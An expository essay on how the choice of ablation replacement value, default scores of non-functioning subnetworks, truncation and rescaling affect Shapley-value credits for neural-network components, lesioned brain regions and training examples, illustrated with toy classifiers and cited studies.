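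All these experiments also remove a few components from a network that otherwise works. Computing the Shapley value also requires the opposite case, in which only a few components remain. *Through the Looking Glass* tested both. When it removed the components its method had picked out for a prediction, zeros, means and resampled values gave results within seven points of one another. When it kept those components and replaced the rest of the model, the model still made the original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values.

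The 33% doesn't show that zero is the better choice. An intact model contains some components that raise the logit of the predicted word and others that lower it. Zeroing everything outside the selected set removes components of both kinds, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model. *Through the Looking Glass* calls zero the least informative replacement for this test for that reason. Resampling has the opposite bias, because the replaced components still affect the output, but in favor of the answer to a different input. A component that joins a small coalition may therefore get Shapley credit for a score that depends mainly on whether the absent components that would lower the logit were zeroed or resampled.

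*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with weights. It replaced damaged weights with zero or with the average of the whole weight matrix, the row or the column. Compared with using zeros, the shift in the model's predictions, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, typically differed by about 2% for the whole-matrix average, 17% for the row average and 55% for the column average. Row and column averages also made the generated text more variable, especially under full ablation.

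Some measures that use several lesions at once are less sensitive to the replacement value. Language models have backup heads, which take over when the heads that normally do a job fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched for the backups in GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task. It first ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, and scored the ranking on a scale where 0.5 is a random order and 1 is perfect. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeros as the replacement value, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with means. A ranking that takes account of which other heads are already missing scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four. The combination of lesions mattered more here than the replacement value, which is encouraging for a method built on combinations. But the model still had most of its heads, and the problem arises in heavily ablated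 coalitions.

### Signals that never occurred in training

Training adjusts each layer to the signals it receives from the intact layers before it. If an experimenter ablates half of the network, the other half receives signals unlike any in its training, and it was never trained to respond sensibly to them. The resulting score may therefore reflect how the network happens to respond to meaningless signals. This objection applies more strongly to Shapley values than to single lesions, because coalitions of each size have the same total weight, 1/n, in a component's average. About half of the weight in that average therefore falls on networks with at least half of their components missing.

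Research on masked inputs has developed the objection furthest. In this research, the players are parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, and removing a pixel usually means painting it black. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any picture full of random black pixels as a dog. Its explanations for a picture of a dog would then depend heavily on how it treats the black pixels. The paper also describes earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on such unnatural inputs. They could then manipulate its Shapley explanations, and even make a biased model look unbiased, without changing its behaviour on real data.

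The same can happen with components. On the balanced test set, A, B and C have credits of 17, 17 and 8. Suppose that A and B are never both silent for a real photograph. Changing the output layer to amplify C's signal whenever both are silent lets C alone reach 70% instead of 50%. The intact network still gives the same answer to every photograph, but C's credit rises to 14.7 and those of A and B fall to 13.7, so C now ranks first. The credits still sum to 42, so checking efficiency would not reveal the change.

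The usual reply is to choose a less disruptive replacement. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends averages because they are less likely to cause activations that never occur in normal operation, but concedes that this only partly solves the problem. An average can itself be unnatural. If a neuron outputs 10 for cats and 0 for dogs, no photograph produces its mean of 5. Several averages together can also form a pattern much stranger than any one of them.

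Li and Janson give the most careful version of the reply. They distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt performance. In deletion, the network loses information it needed. In spoofing, the replacement gives the network false information, so that it processes the input as if it were a different one or receives contradictory signals that it has never had to reconcile. They argue that only deletion should count towards a component's importance. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes all of the component's information about the input, whatever the replacement's value, so if one such replacement does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. The fitted constant does the least damage of these replacements, even compared with random ones, because a random replacement's loss is the average of the losses that its possible values would cause,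 and an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it.

The measured excess is large. Li and Janson ablated single attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They compared the damage with that from using contrasting inputs, which they consider the best of the older methods when such inputs are available.

| Replacement | Damage under fitted constants, as a share of the damage under this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with contrasting inputs |
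|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, then, nearly nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation comes from using zero as the replacement value rather than from the loss of information. Fitted constants do less damage by construction, so the first column shows only how much the choice of replacement matters. The correlations are better evidence that the remaining damage is meaningful, because the fitted constants need not agree with contrasting inputs.

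Li and Janson also removed most of the model at once, which is closer to what a Shapley value requires. They searched for circuits, small sets of connections that can do the task while everything else is ablated. With 1,000 connections left, the best circuit under fitted constants differed from the intact model's predictions by 32% less than the best under contrasting inputs, 62% less than under means and 88% less than under resampled values. They then compared automatically found circuits with ones that other researchers had worked out by hand. Under fitted constants, the automatic search could improve on the hand-made circuit by 29% on the Mary-and-John task and by 42% on a year-completion task. Under the other methods, it found smaller circuits that were 70 to 85% better. Li and Janson take this as a point in favour of fitted constants, since people who studied the model closely should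 have found roughly the right parts. That is plausible, but it assumes that the hand-made circuits are good, and one could equally use the same numbers to question them.

Li and Janson acknowledge that fitted constants reduce spoofing without eliminating it, because every value a component can take may carry information to the network. Fitted constants also make Shapley values harder to compute. The best constant for a component depends on which others are missing, so each coalition needs its own fit. A thousand random orders of 51 connections, as in the Space Invaders study, involve up to 51,000 coalitions, and each would need a small training run. Refitting also confounds the marginal contribution of a component i, because restoring i changes the constants of the components that are still absent, and i gets the credit or blame for the whole difference.

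It takes less computation to fit one set of constants and use it for all coalitions. Li and Janson do something similar in their circuit search, training the constants while sampling different sets of connections. The constants are then a compromise over many coalitions rather than the best choice for any particular one. This seems reasonable for Shapley values, as long as the experimenter reports the score of the fully ablated network under those same constants.

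Zero ablation can still be appropriate. *Thinking Sparks!* deliberately uses it to find out what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely, and found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group from another. Deleting a component has the same effect as setting its output to zero, including any spoofing, unless the engineer folds its average output into the next layer's biases. A fitted or average value is the better reference for finding out which components carry information about the input.

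### Brains with every region lesioned

Stroke researchers can't observe the fully lesioned state, and most of the partial lesions they need don't occur in their patients either. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which makes 256 combinations of intact and lesioned regions per side. About half of their 148 patients had damage on each side. Many had similar lesions, so classing every region as either intact or lesioned produced only 37 different combinations on the left and 40 on the right.

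To get the other scores, Zavaglia and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, to predict a patient's score on a common scale of stroke severity from the pattern of lesions. They used it to predict scores for all 256 combinations, including the one with every region lesioned, and computed exact Shapley values from the predictions. In tests on patients left out of the training, the predictions came within three points of the true score in 54% of cases for the left side and 53% for the right, compared with about 35% for shuffled scores.

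The credits depended heavily on how Zavaglia and colleagues prepared the training data. One version of the model was trained on the percentage of each region that was damaged, and another on whether each region was intact or lesioned. With the simplest kind of support vector machine, the two versions produced unrelated rankings of the regions, with rank correlations of −0.21 on the left and −0.05 on the right. A more flexible kind gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.46. Replacing the full calculation with 100 random orders made almost no difference. The uncertainty comes from the invented scores, so sampling more orders doesn't reduce it.

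"Every region lesioned" means different things in the two versions. In the plain division, a region counts as lesioned if its damage exceeds the median among patients with any damage there. For the large lobes of the cortex, that median is usually a small part of the region, so the reference state is a brain with more than the typical damage in each of its eight regions. In the other version, the reference state is the complete destruction of one side, and no patient had damage close to that. But this kind of classifier can only predict scores that occur in its training data. The worst patient in the sample had 21 points on a scale that goes up to 42, so the predicted score for a destroyed hemisphere can't be worse than 21. Since a patient without symptoms has 0 points, the credits can sum to at most 21, and v(∅) is in effect the score of a badly affected patient who is still alive. Zavaglia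 and colleagues publish normalized credits, which no longer show this total.

The choice of players also affects the reference state. Toba, Zavaglia and colleagues (2020), in *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention*, studied 25 patients whose strokes had damaged the right side of the brain. Their players were 11 bundles of nerve fibres and a twelfth called the "rest of the brain", which represents damage to all the white matter outside those bundles. Including this twelfth player makes the empty coalition a person who has lost the remaining white matter too, rather than one who has lost the 11 bundles and is otherwise healthy. Any loss of performance that the 11 bundles don't explain can then be assigned to the twelfth player instead of distorting the bundles' credits.

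A high credit for the rest of the brain therefore suggests that the list of players is missing something important, as Toba and colleagues say. In one of their three tests, which asks patients to cross out every letter A on a page, the rest of the brain was among the three strongest contributors. Only 19 patients had completed that test, and the model predicted its results correctly in 68% of cases, against 50% by chance, so that ranking may be noise.

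A low credit is harder to interpret. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* began with 150 regions and the rest of the brain, and repeatedly merged the weakest regions into the rest until only a few remained and the rest's contribution was still not significant. Three fibre tracts on the right side remained, all plausibly involved in moving the left arm and leg, but the primary motor cortex was merged into the rest. Toba and colleagues caution that a small but vital region can become diluted in such a large remainder. Damage to the rest is measured as a proportion of its whole volume, so losing that region barely changes the measurement. They also had few patients with damage to the motor cortex, and people often recover from such damage by the time of the test, six months after the stroke.

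In this study the score was 1 for normal movement and 0 for a deficit. If the model predicts one of these two values for every combination, the credits can only sum to 1, 0 or −1. They sum to 1 when the model predicts normal movement for the intact brain and a deficit for the fully lesioned one. Toba and colleagues averaged the credits over 1,000 random resamplings of their patients, so the published total should be close to the share of resamplings in which the model got both predictions right.

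How much the model improves on a baseline also depends on the reference state. The model was correct for 95% of the patients. Toba and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 80%, which they obtained by shuffling the scores, the equivalent of resampling. But only 30 of the 272 patients had the deficit, so the best constant predictor, which labels everyone normal, would be correct for 89%. The model's improvement over that predictor is 6 percentage points, compared with 15 over the shuffled scores.

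*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, an early account of the method, adopts the game theorists' convention that v(∅) is zero. The example in *Working with groundtruth models*, part of the msapy software documentation, does not follow this convention. Its toy brain scores about 100 when intact, and lesioning the one region that matters takes away 50 points. The fully lesioned brain therefore still scores 50, and the credits also sum to 50.

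A simulation can assign a healthy score to the fully lesioned state. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) took the real lesions of 581 patients and simulated performance using rules they had chosen, so they knew which regions the analysis should identify. In one rule, two regions inhibit each other, and performance is 2xy/(x² + y²), where x and y are the intact fractions of the two regions. Performance is 1 when both are intact and 0 when only one is. When both are completely lesioned, the formula gives 0/0, and Zavaglia and colleagues set performance to 1. The Sprague effect lends this choice some support. But with v(N) and v(∅) both equal to 1, the exact Shapley values sum to zero. Restoring a region lowers performance by 1 if it is restored first and raises it by 1 if it is restored second, so each region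 gets a Shapley value of zero, even though performance depends only on these two regions. If they had set the undefined score to 0, each region would have had a Shapley value of one half.

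## How non-functioning subnetworks affect each component's credit

In that two-region simulation, both regions would have gained equally because the score that changed belonged to the empty coalition. Most networks also have nonempty coalitions that can't do the task. For instance, in the cat-and-dog classifier, neuron C alone scores 50, the same as the empty coalition. The scores of these non-functioning coalitions come from a default answer or from noise. When those scores change, credit can move from one component to another, sometimes enough to reverse their ranking.

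### Sorting the coalitions by size

The effects are easiest to see if we sort the coalitions in the Shapley formula by size. For a component i, let Pₛ be the average score of the coalitions of s components that include i, and let Mₛ be the average score of those of the same size that leave i out. Then

φᵢ = [v(N) − v(∅)]/n + (1/n) Σ (Pₛ − Mₛ),

where the sum runs over the sizes s = 1 to n − 1. The first term is an equal share of the total. The second is a correction, positive if coalitions with i tend to beat coalitions of the same size without it.

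To derive this, we use the fact that i occupies each position equally often among the n! orders. In position s, i turns a coalition of s − 1 components without i into one of s components with it, so its average contribution there is Pₛ − Mₛ₋₁. Summing over all positions adds each P once and subtracts each M once. The only coalition of size n is the full network, so Pₙ = v(N), and likewise M₀ = v(∅). The remaining terms pair up by size as Pₛ − Mₛ.

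In the cat-and-dog classifier, the equal share is 42/3 = 14 points. Neuron A alone scores 80, while the other two average 65 on their own, a difference of 15. Pairs with A average 86, while the pair without it scores 92, a difference of −6. A's credit is therefore 14 + (15 − 6)/3 = 17, as before. For C, the differences are −30 and 12, so its credit is 14 + (−30 + 12)/3 = 8.

Suppose that v(∅) rises by δ and all other scores stay the same. Only the equal share contains v(∅), so every credit falls by δ/n. The ranking and the differences between credits don't change, but a null component, which should get zero, now gets −δ/n. If v(∅) falls instead, as when a programmer enters 0 for a fully ablated classifier that actually scores 50, null components gain credit.

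If the experimenter adds δ to the score of every coalition with fewer than k components, for any k from 1 to n, Pₛ and Mₛ rise by the same amount at each affected size, so the corrections don't change. The empty coalition's score also rises by δ, so every credit again falls by δ/n, just as it would if only the empty coalition's score had changed. If the experimenter adds δ to all of those small coalitions except the empty one, no credit changes.

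### Components that switch the network on

Whether a network still works usually depends on which components are left, not just how many. Suppose a network of three components A, B and C works only if it has A and at least one of the other two. Its accuracies, this time as fractions, are v({A, B}) = 0.90, v({A, C}) = 0.80 and v(N) = 0.95. The other five coalitions don't function, and each scores d.

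Let f(S) be 1 if the coalition S functions and 0 if it doesn't. Let u(S) be the score of a functioning coalition, and zero for any other. Then every score can be written as

v(S) = u(S) + d − d·f(S).

For a functioning coalition the two d's cancel, and for a non-functioning one only d remains. Credits add up when score functions do, and a constant gives nobody any credit, so

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(u) − d·φᵢ(f).

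Each component's credit therefore falls by d times its Shapley value in the game f, whose value is 1 when the network functions and 0 when it doesn't. This is the same kind of game as Serrano's parliament, where a coalition either passes the bill or fails to. A component's Shapley value φᵢ(f), or switch-on share, is the share of orders in which restoring i makes the network start to work, minus the share in which it makes a working network fail. The switch-on shares add up to 1 if the intact network works and the fully ablated one doesn't.

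In the example, B switches the network on only in the order A, B, C, and C does so only in the order A, C, B. In the other four of the six possible orders, A switches it on.

| Component | Switch-on share | Credit at d = 0.4 | Credit at d = 0.5 | Credit at d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.200 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

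When d rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the total falls by 0.2, and two thirds of that drop comes from A's credit, even though the working coalitions' scores don't change.

In the two earlier results, all components have equal switch-on shares. If the network works whenever at least k components are present, each component is the k-th to arrive in 1/n of the orders, so each loses d/n of credit. The formula also applies when non-functioning coalitions have different scores, as long as they all rise or fall by the same amount.

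If an experimenter corrects only the empty coalition's value, a null component can receive credit. Suppose we add a null component D. At d = 0.5, D correctly gets zero credit. If the experimenter then sets v(∅) to 0 but leaves the other non-functioning coalitions at 0.5, each of the four components gains 0.5/4, so D gets 0.125. That is more than B or C got before the change. The credits now add up to 0.95, the intact network's accuracy, which might make the calculation look correct.

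Setting every non-functioning coalition to 0 also gives credits that add up to 0.95 (0.60, 0.20 and 0.15). D still gets zero because a null component never changes a coalition's score, so adding it can't make a non-functioning coalition function, at least if "functioning" depends on the score. This method treats default answers as worthless more consistently, but the credits then depend on where the experimenter sets the threshold for functioning. A coalition that scores 0.51 and barely functions keeps its full score, while one that scores 0.50 is set to 0.

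### Reversed rankings

The ranking in the table is the same at all three values of d, but in other networks it can change with d. Suppose a network has two components, A and Q, where A works alone and Q only improves it. Let v({A}) = 0.60 and v({A, Q}) = 0.95, and let the empty coalition and {Q} both score d. The network starts working when A is added, whether A comes first or second, so A's credit is 0.775 − d. Q's credit is 0.175 whatever d is. At d = 0.50, A's credit is 0.275 and A ranks first. At d = 0.65, A's credit is 0.125 and Q ranks first.

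At d = 0.65, the working component A scores less than a network that doesn't work at all, which might be a reason to dismiss this case. The ranking of credits also reverses in the cat-and-dog classifier, without that oddity. Suppose that on the test set of 70 cats and 30 dogs, A and B each still score 80 alone and the intact network still scores 92. The duplicates A and B each have a switch-on share of one half, and C has none. A and B each get a credit of 42 − d/2, and C gets 8.

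| Answer of the non-functioning network | d | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always "dog" | 30 | 27 | 27 | 8 | 62 |
| always "cat" | 70 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 |

So C ranks last in one case and first in the other, although every working coalition scores well above the default in both. The two cases differ only in what the output layer produces when it has no useful signal. That difference may be worth knowing, but it is a poor reason to change which neuron we consider most important.

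In general, two components swap places when d passes the value

[φᵢ(u) − φⱼ(u)] / [φᵢ(f) − φⱼ(f)].

A and C in the classifier swap ranks at a default score of (42 − 8)/0.5 = 68. Components with equal switch-on shares, such as B and C in the three-component network, never swap. Anyone reporting a ranking could therefore check whether any swap occurs within the plausible range of default scores.

The problem is worse when non-functioning coalitions don't all give the same default answer. In the three-component network at d = 0.4, suppose that whenever B is present without A, the broken network switches to the more common class and scores 0.6. B then gets credit for this switch in every order in which it precedes A, and A adds less in those orders. B gains ten percentage points of credit for changing one useless answer into another. A and B now tie at 0.233 each, whereas A previously had two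 and a half times as much credit as B. The sum of all credits is still 0.55.

### Inception-v3 after losing a tenth of its filters

Ghorbani and Zou encountered non-functioning coalitions on a much larger scale. Their main network, the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters. They removed filters in random order, repeating this 100 times, and found that the network broke after losing about 10% of them. SqueezeNet, their gender classifier, has 2,976 filters and broke after losing about a fifth. A typical coalition of most sizes is therefore a broken network, and Inception-v3 with a random half of its filters performs about as badly as it does with none.

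They used this to save computation, with a technique they call early truncation. Their algorithm starts with the intact network and removes filters one at a time in a random order. Once accuracy drops below a threshold, the algorithm treats the network as dead and stops evaluating it. It carries the last score forward, so every remaining filter in that order gets a marginal contribution of zero. Most runs on Inception-v3 ended before 1,500 filters were removed, which saved more than 90% of the evaluations.

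The paper gives two thresholds for Inception-v3, 20% in its appendix on implementation and 10% in its appendix on truncation. The released script, *cb_run.py*, sets the threshold at 20 percentage points above chance, with chance set at one in a thousand. It stops a run only after six low scores in a row, presumably so that a brief dip doesn't end the run early.

With truncation, the intermediate scores in each order still cancel, but the last score is the one at which the run stopped, so the credits sum on average to v(N) minus the stopping score. The removal experiments start from an accuracy of 74%, so the credits should sum to a little over 54 points with a threshold of 20% and a little over 64 with a threshold of 10%. If the fully ablated network is right about once in a thousand images, the total without truncation would be about 74, so truncation leaves about 20 or 10 of those points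 unassigned.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the zeros by saying that performance becomes zero or negligible when few filters remain. That is true of the fully ablated network, but an accuracy of 20% is still 200 times chance. The contributions that the algorithm skips must add up to the missing 20 points, so they can't all be zero.

Truncation roughly amounts to raising the default score from 0.1% to the threshold, so the lost points should be divided among the filters according to their switch-on shares. If the shares were equal, each filter would lose about 0.0012 points, far less than the algorithm's error tolerance of 0.01 points. But a few filters matter much more than the others. Removing the 10 filters with the highest credits lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 left it at chance. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference.

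Still, the top filters can't fully explain the collapse. A random tenth of the network contains on average only three of the top 30, and losing those three would probably not cause the collapse alone. The collapse after random removals seems to come largely from many small losses, which suggests that ordinary filters together contribute much of what switches the network on. If so, the missing points are spread thinly over thousands of filters, though each critical filter loses more. The critical filters very likely stay at the top, because their credits are so much higher to begin with.

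Truncation seems harmless for finding critical filters. Ghorbani and Zou compared their fast algorithm with plain random sampling on SqueezeNet and found a rank correlation of 0.988 between the credits, although subtracting the same amount from every credit wouldn't change a rank correlation. They also found that it took twice as many filters chosen by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, as filters chosen by their own ranking to do the same damage to Inception-v3.

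Truncation even has an advantage over the full calculation, which depends heavily on badly damaged networks. With truncation, each filter is among the first 1,500 removed in fewer than 9% of the orders, and in the rest its contribution counts as zero. The credits therefore reflect a filter's effect while more than 90% of the network is intact, scaled down by a factor of more than ten. A filter gets little credit for changing the default output of a network that no longer works. A null filter still gets exactly zero, because removing it never changes the score. The only drawback is that the credits no longer add up to the total that efficiency requires.

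*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) truncates the calculation in the same way. It treats each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as a player, and removes at most four layers at a time, citing the earlier finding that performance falls to random guessing when many layers are missing. The calculation never uses the fully ablated model's score, so there is no reason to expect the credits to add up to a total that includes it.

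### Two default answers in a gender classifier

SqueezeNet's full credits sum to 58 points if the broken network's default answer scores 40%, or 38 if it scores 60%. Ghorbani and Zou set the threshold for this network at 60%, the higher of those two scores. If accuracy falls just below 60% as filters are removed, the run stops there, and the credits for that removal order sum to about 38. If the network instead predicts only the more common class, it scores exactly 60%, which is not below the threshold, so the run continues until the network switches to the rarer class. The credits then sum to 58, and the filter whose removal caused the switch gets 20 points. A threshold a few points higher would prevent this.

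A balanced test set prevents it too. To find the filters responsible for unequal treatment, Ghorbani and Zou tested the same network on a set of faces with equal numbers of black women, white women, black men and white men. A broken network that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this set, whichever answer it gives. The intact network scored 84.9%, so without truncation the credits sum to 34.9 points in either case. Removing the filters with the most negative credits raised accuracy to 91.7% overall and from 54.7% to 81.9% for black women. Some of these filters evidently lowered the working network's accuracy, and the improvement from removing them doesn't depend on the credits' sum.

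In another experiment, the dead network's score lies in the middle of the scale. Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that make Inception-v3 vulnerable to an adversary, who alters images imperceptibly so that the network predicts a randomly chosen class. Their score was the adversary's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images. The intact network scores about 100 − 74 = 26. A dead network is neither fooled as intended nor accurate, so it scores about 0. After they removed the 16 filters with the highest credits, the adversary succeeded in 0.1% of cases and clean accuracy was 67%, for a score of about −67.

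The full credits would therefore sum to about 26 points, while removing 16 filters changed the score by 93 points. The two numbers needn't match, since Shapley values average over many coalitions. But the total is a poor measure of vulnerability. A filter that makes a non-functioning network work gets positive credit if the adversary can fool the resulting network, and negative credit if that network is robust.

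Training can reduce the number of non-functioning coalitions. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which disables each filter with a probability of one half at every training step, so that the network learns to work with filters missing. With all its filters, this network was slightly less accurate than the first, at 95.0%. It withstood the removal of almost half of its filters when those with the lowest credits were removed first, and its credits were more concentrated around zero. Removing the 30 filters with the highest credits still ruined it. Dropout leaves the two default scores at 40% and 60%, so the total credit still differs by 20 points depending on which one is used.

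### Training sets too small to train on

A partly ablated network still produces some output, but when the players are training examples instead of components, a small coalition may not produce a model at all. In data valuation, v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S, and each example's credit is meant to reflect its value, for instance to decide how much to pay its supplier. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) describes an analyst who fits an ordinary linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. The Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, so a tenth of the weight in every record's credit falls on coalitions whose score is undefined.

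The analyst could reasonably switch to a regularised regression for those coalitions, since it does have a unique solution. The analyst could also decide that no company would act on so little data, and give those coalitions the score of the empty set. Diehl and Wilson argue that the original task determines only how the method behaves on the full dataset. They define an ambiguity set of all score functions that use the same performance measure and the same trained models for coalitions of at least a certain size, and differ only for smaller ones. Every function in the set describes the same final model.

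In practice, the minimum coalition size is often left at the software's default. OpenDataVal, a software package for data valuation, ignores coalitions of fewer than five training examples unless the user changes the setting. Diehl and Wilson point out that it does this whatever the learning method or dataset. Five examples may be enough to estimate an average, but they are far too few for a regression with 100 variables.

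Experiments on three classification tasks and two regression tasks measured how much this matters. Every coalition below a threshold size got the score of an untrained model, and the threshold varied from zero to 10% of the dataset. On a credit dataset, moving from the least to the most favourable threshold raised the median example's Shapley value by about five times the average value, and some examples gained up to 15 times the average. Across all the tests, which also varied the performance measure, these choices determined whether between 2% and 5% of examples would survive a filter that drops the bottom 10%. When only the threshold varied, rankings by the Banzhaf value, which gives small coalitions less weight, were much more stable.

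These shifts are consistent with the second result above, under which adding the same amount to every coalition below some size moves every credit equally. The fallback instead replaces the small coalitions' scores with a single number, which erases the differences between them. In the formula sorted by size, the terms Pₛ − Mₛ below the threshold become zero. The equal share stays the same because v(N) and v(∅) haven't changed.

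In the cat-and-dog classifier, the effect is large enough to move C from last to first. If each neuron alone gets the empty coalition's score of 50 on the balanced test set, A and B lose the benefit of working alone, and their credits each fall from 17 to 12. C's credit rises from 8 to 18. The credits sum to 42 in both cases.

A threshold on size can also reward components that do nothing. If a dead neuron D is added to A, B and C, and single neurons still score 50, then A scores 50 alone but 80 with D, because pairs are large enough for their real scores to count. D gets 5 points of credit. Truncation by score, as in Neuron Shapley, doesn't have this defect, which is a good reason to define non-functioning coalitions by performance rather than size.

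The fallback probably matters less for networks than for data. A model trained on a few dozen examples is often poor but usable, and its performance depends on which examples it had, so erasing those differences changes the credit a lot. In Inception-v3, nearly all coalitions with fewer than half of the filters are equally non-functional, so giving them all the score of the empty coalition would change very little. For such a network, what matters is the score assigned to a non-functioning network and which components make it function.

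The choice of performance measure also affects that default score. On the test set of 70 cats and 30 dogs, suppose we replace accuracy with the F1 score for dogs, which combines the share of dogs that the classifier finds with the share of its "dog" answers that are right. The intact classifier's score falls from 92 to about 87. The score of a broken classifier that always answers "cat" falls from 70 to 0, while the score of one that always answers "dog" rises from 30 to about 46. So a change of measure that moves the intact classifier's score by only about 5 points can move the default score by 70, which changes the components' credits too.

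Tamine, Heymann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, ranked the training examples in eight public datasets by Shapley value, once under accuracy and once under F1. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from 0.95 on the BREAST dataset to −0.47 on CREDIT, and was −0.19 on TITANIC. On CREDIT and TITANIC, examples that rank high under one measure tend to rank low under the other. They conclude that in such cases the credits aren't a reliable guide to what an example is worth.

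Default answers may be part of the reason. Accuracy and F1 can both be computed from the share of test cases that the model correctly labels positive and the share that it labels positive at all. On TITANIC, Tamine and colleagues found that an example's effects on these two shares agreed best in training sets of intermediate size and worst in very small and very large ones. One would expect models that give a single answer when training sets are very small, but default answers wouldn't explain the disagreement in very large sets.

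Diehl and Wilson also warn that a dishonest analyst could exploit the ambiguity. Because the credits are sums over coalition sizes, the analyst can choose the most favourable treatment for each size separately, without trying every combination. If the analyst stores the average scores for each size, one round of sampling is enough to compare all the thresholds. They add that the axioms matter in practice only if the people affected agree on how to define and score the hypothetical models.

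A researcher who computes Shapley values for a network's components has already scored a coalition at every step of every sampled order. These scores are enough to calculate each component's switch-on share without running the network again. The share is how often restoring the component brings the score above the default level, minus how often it does the reverse. The researcher can then publish each component's credit at the measured default score alongside its switch-on share, so that readers can work out the credits for any other default score and check whether the ranking changes.

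## Rescaling credits to shares of a total

Readers can recompute every credit from the default score and the switch-on shares, but most would rather have a percentage, such as "A provides 59% of the performance". Several totals could serve as the denominator. Dividing all of a network's credits by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking or their ratios. In the three-component network, A's credit is 2.5 times B's when the default score d is 0.4 and twice B's when d is 0.6, whichever total we divide by. Rescaling matters when comparing credits across networks or tasks, or when reading a credit as part of a whole.

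### What to divide by

The intact three-component network scores 0.95, so its credits sum to 0.95 − d.

| Divisor | A's share at d = 0.4 | A's share at d = 0.5 | A's share at d = 0.6 | Sum of all shares at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(N) | 35.1% | 28.1% | 21.1% | 47.4% |
| v(N) − v(∅) | 60.6% | 59.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Sum of absolute credits | 60.6% | 59.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Sum of squared credits (each credit squared first) | 81.8% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 100% |
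| Gap between chance (0.5) and perfect (1) | 66.7% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 90% |

Dividing a component's credit by v(N) is meant to give its share of the network's total performance. Fakhar and Hilgetag's 23% for a connection in their Space Invaders controller is one such share. These shares sum to 1 − v(∅)/v(N), so at d = 0.5 more than half of the performance is assigned to no component. The shares also depend on where the performance scale has its zero. In the balanced cat-and-dog test, neuron A is credited with 17 of the intact network's 92 points of accuracy, or 18%. Measured by error, A's credit is −17 and the intact network scores 8, so A's share is −212%. Error-based shares become more extreme as the network improves, because its error gets closer to zero.

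Dividing each credit by v(N) − v(∅) solves both problems. The shares sum to 100%, and A's share is 17/42, or about 40%, whether one measures accuracy or error. Replacing v with a + b·v leaves the shares unchanged, because a drops out of every difference and b cancels in the division.

The shares can still depend on the reference state. In the three-component network, A's share is

(0.6 − 2d/3) / (0.95 − d).

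A's share changes little as d rises because it is 63% at d = 0, close to A's switch-on share of 67%, so A's credit and the total shrink in nearly the same proportion. C's share in the cat-and-dog classifier changes more. On the test set of 70 cats and 30 dogs, C has 13% of the total if the broken network always answers "dog" and 36% if it always answers "cat".

Expressing credits as shares of the gap between chance and perfect performance is useful for comparing networks, because the gap is the same for every network on a given test. Suppose a second network scores only 0.60 and one of its components has 60% of the gain over 0.5. This component looks as important as A when each is measured relative to its own network, but it has only 12% of the gap, while A has 53%. However, chance need not equal v(∅). At d = 0.4 the broken network scores below chance, so the shares of the gap sum to 110%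 even though the intact network still makes mistakes. Many scores also have no perfect value. In Space Invaders, one could take the random player's 148 points as the floor and the human's 1,652 as the ceiling, and a credit of 80 would then be about 5%.

### Shares of −267% and 400%

When the intact network scores barely higher than the fully ablated one, v(N) − v(∅) is a poor divisor. Suppose nearly all the test cases belong to one class, so that the fully ablated three-component network scores 0.94 or 0.96 by always predicting that class, while the working coalitions keep their scores.

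| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits at d = 0.94, in points | −2.7 | 4.3 | −0.7 | 1 |
| Shares of v(N) − v(∅) | −267% | 433% | −67% | 100% |
| Shares of the absolute sum | −35% | 57% | −9% | 13% |
| Credits at d = 0.96, in points | −4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Shares of v(N) − v(∅) | 400% | −400% | 100% | 100% |
| Shares of the absolute sum | −44% | 44% | −11% | −11% |

A's credit is negative in both cases, but its share of the total, v(N) − v(∅), goes from −267% to 400% because the total changes sign. At d = 0.95 the total is zero, so the shares are undefined. A share above 100% can be correct, because if some components have negative credits, the positive credits must add up to more than the total.

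Dividing by the sum of absolute credits keeps every share between −100% and 100% and preserves each credit's sign. The divisor is zero only if every credit is zero. If no credit is negative, the result is the same as dividing by v(N) − v(∅). If the credits have mixed signs, the shares do not sum to 100%, because each is a fraction of the combined size of the increases and decreases rather than of the performance.

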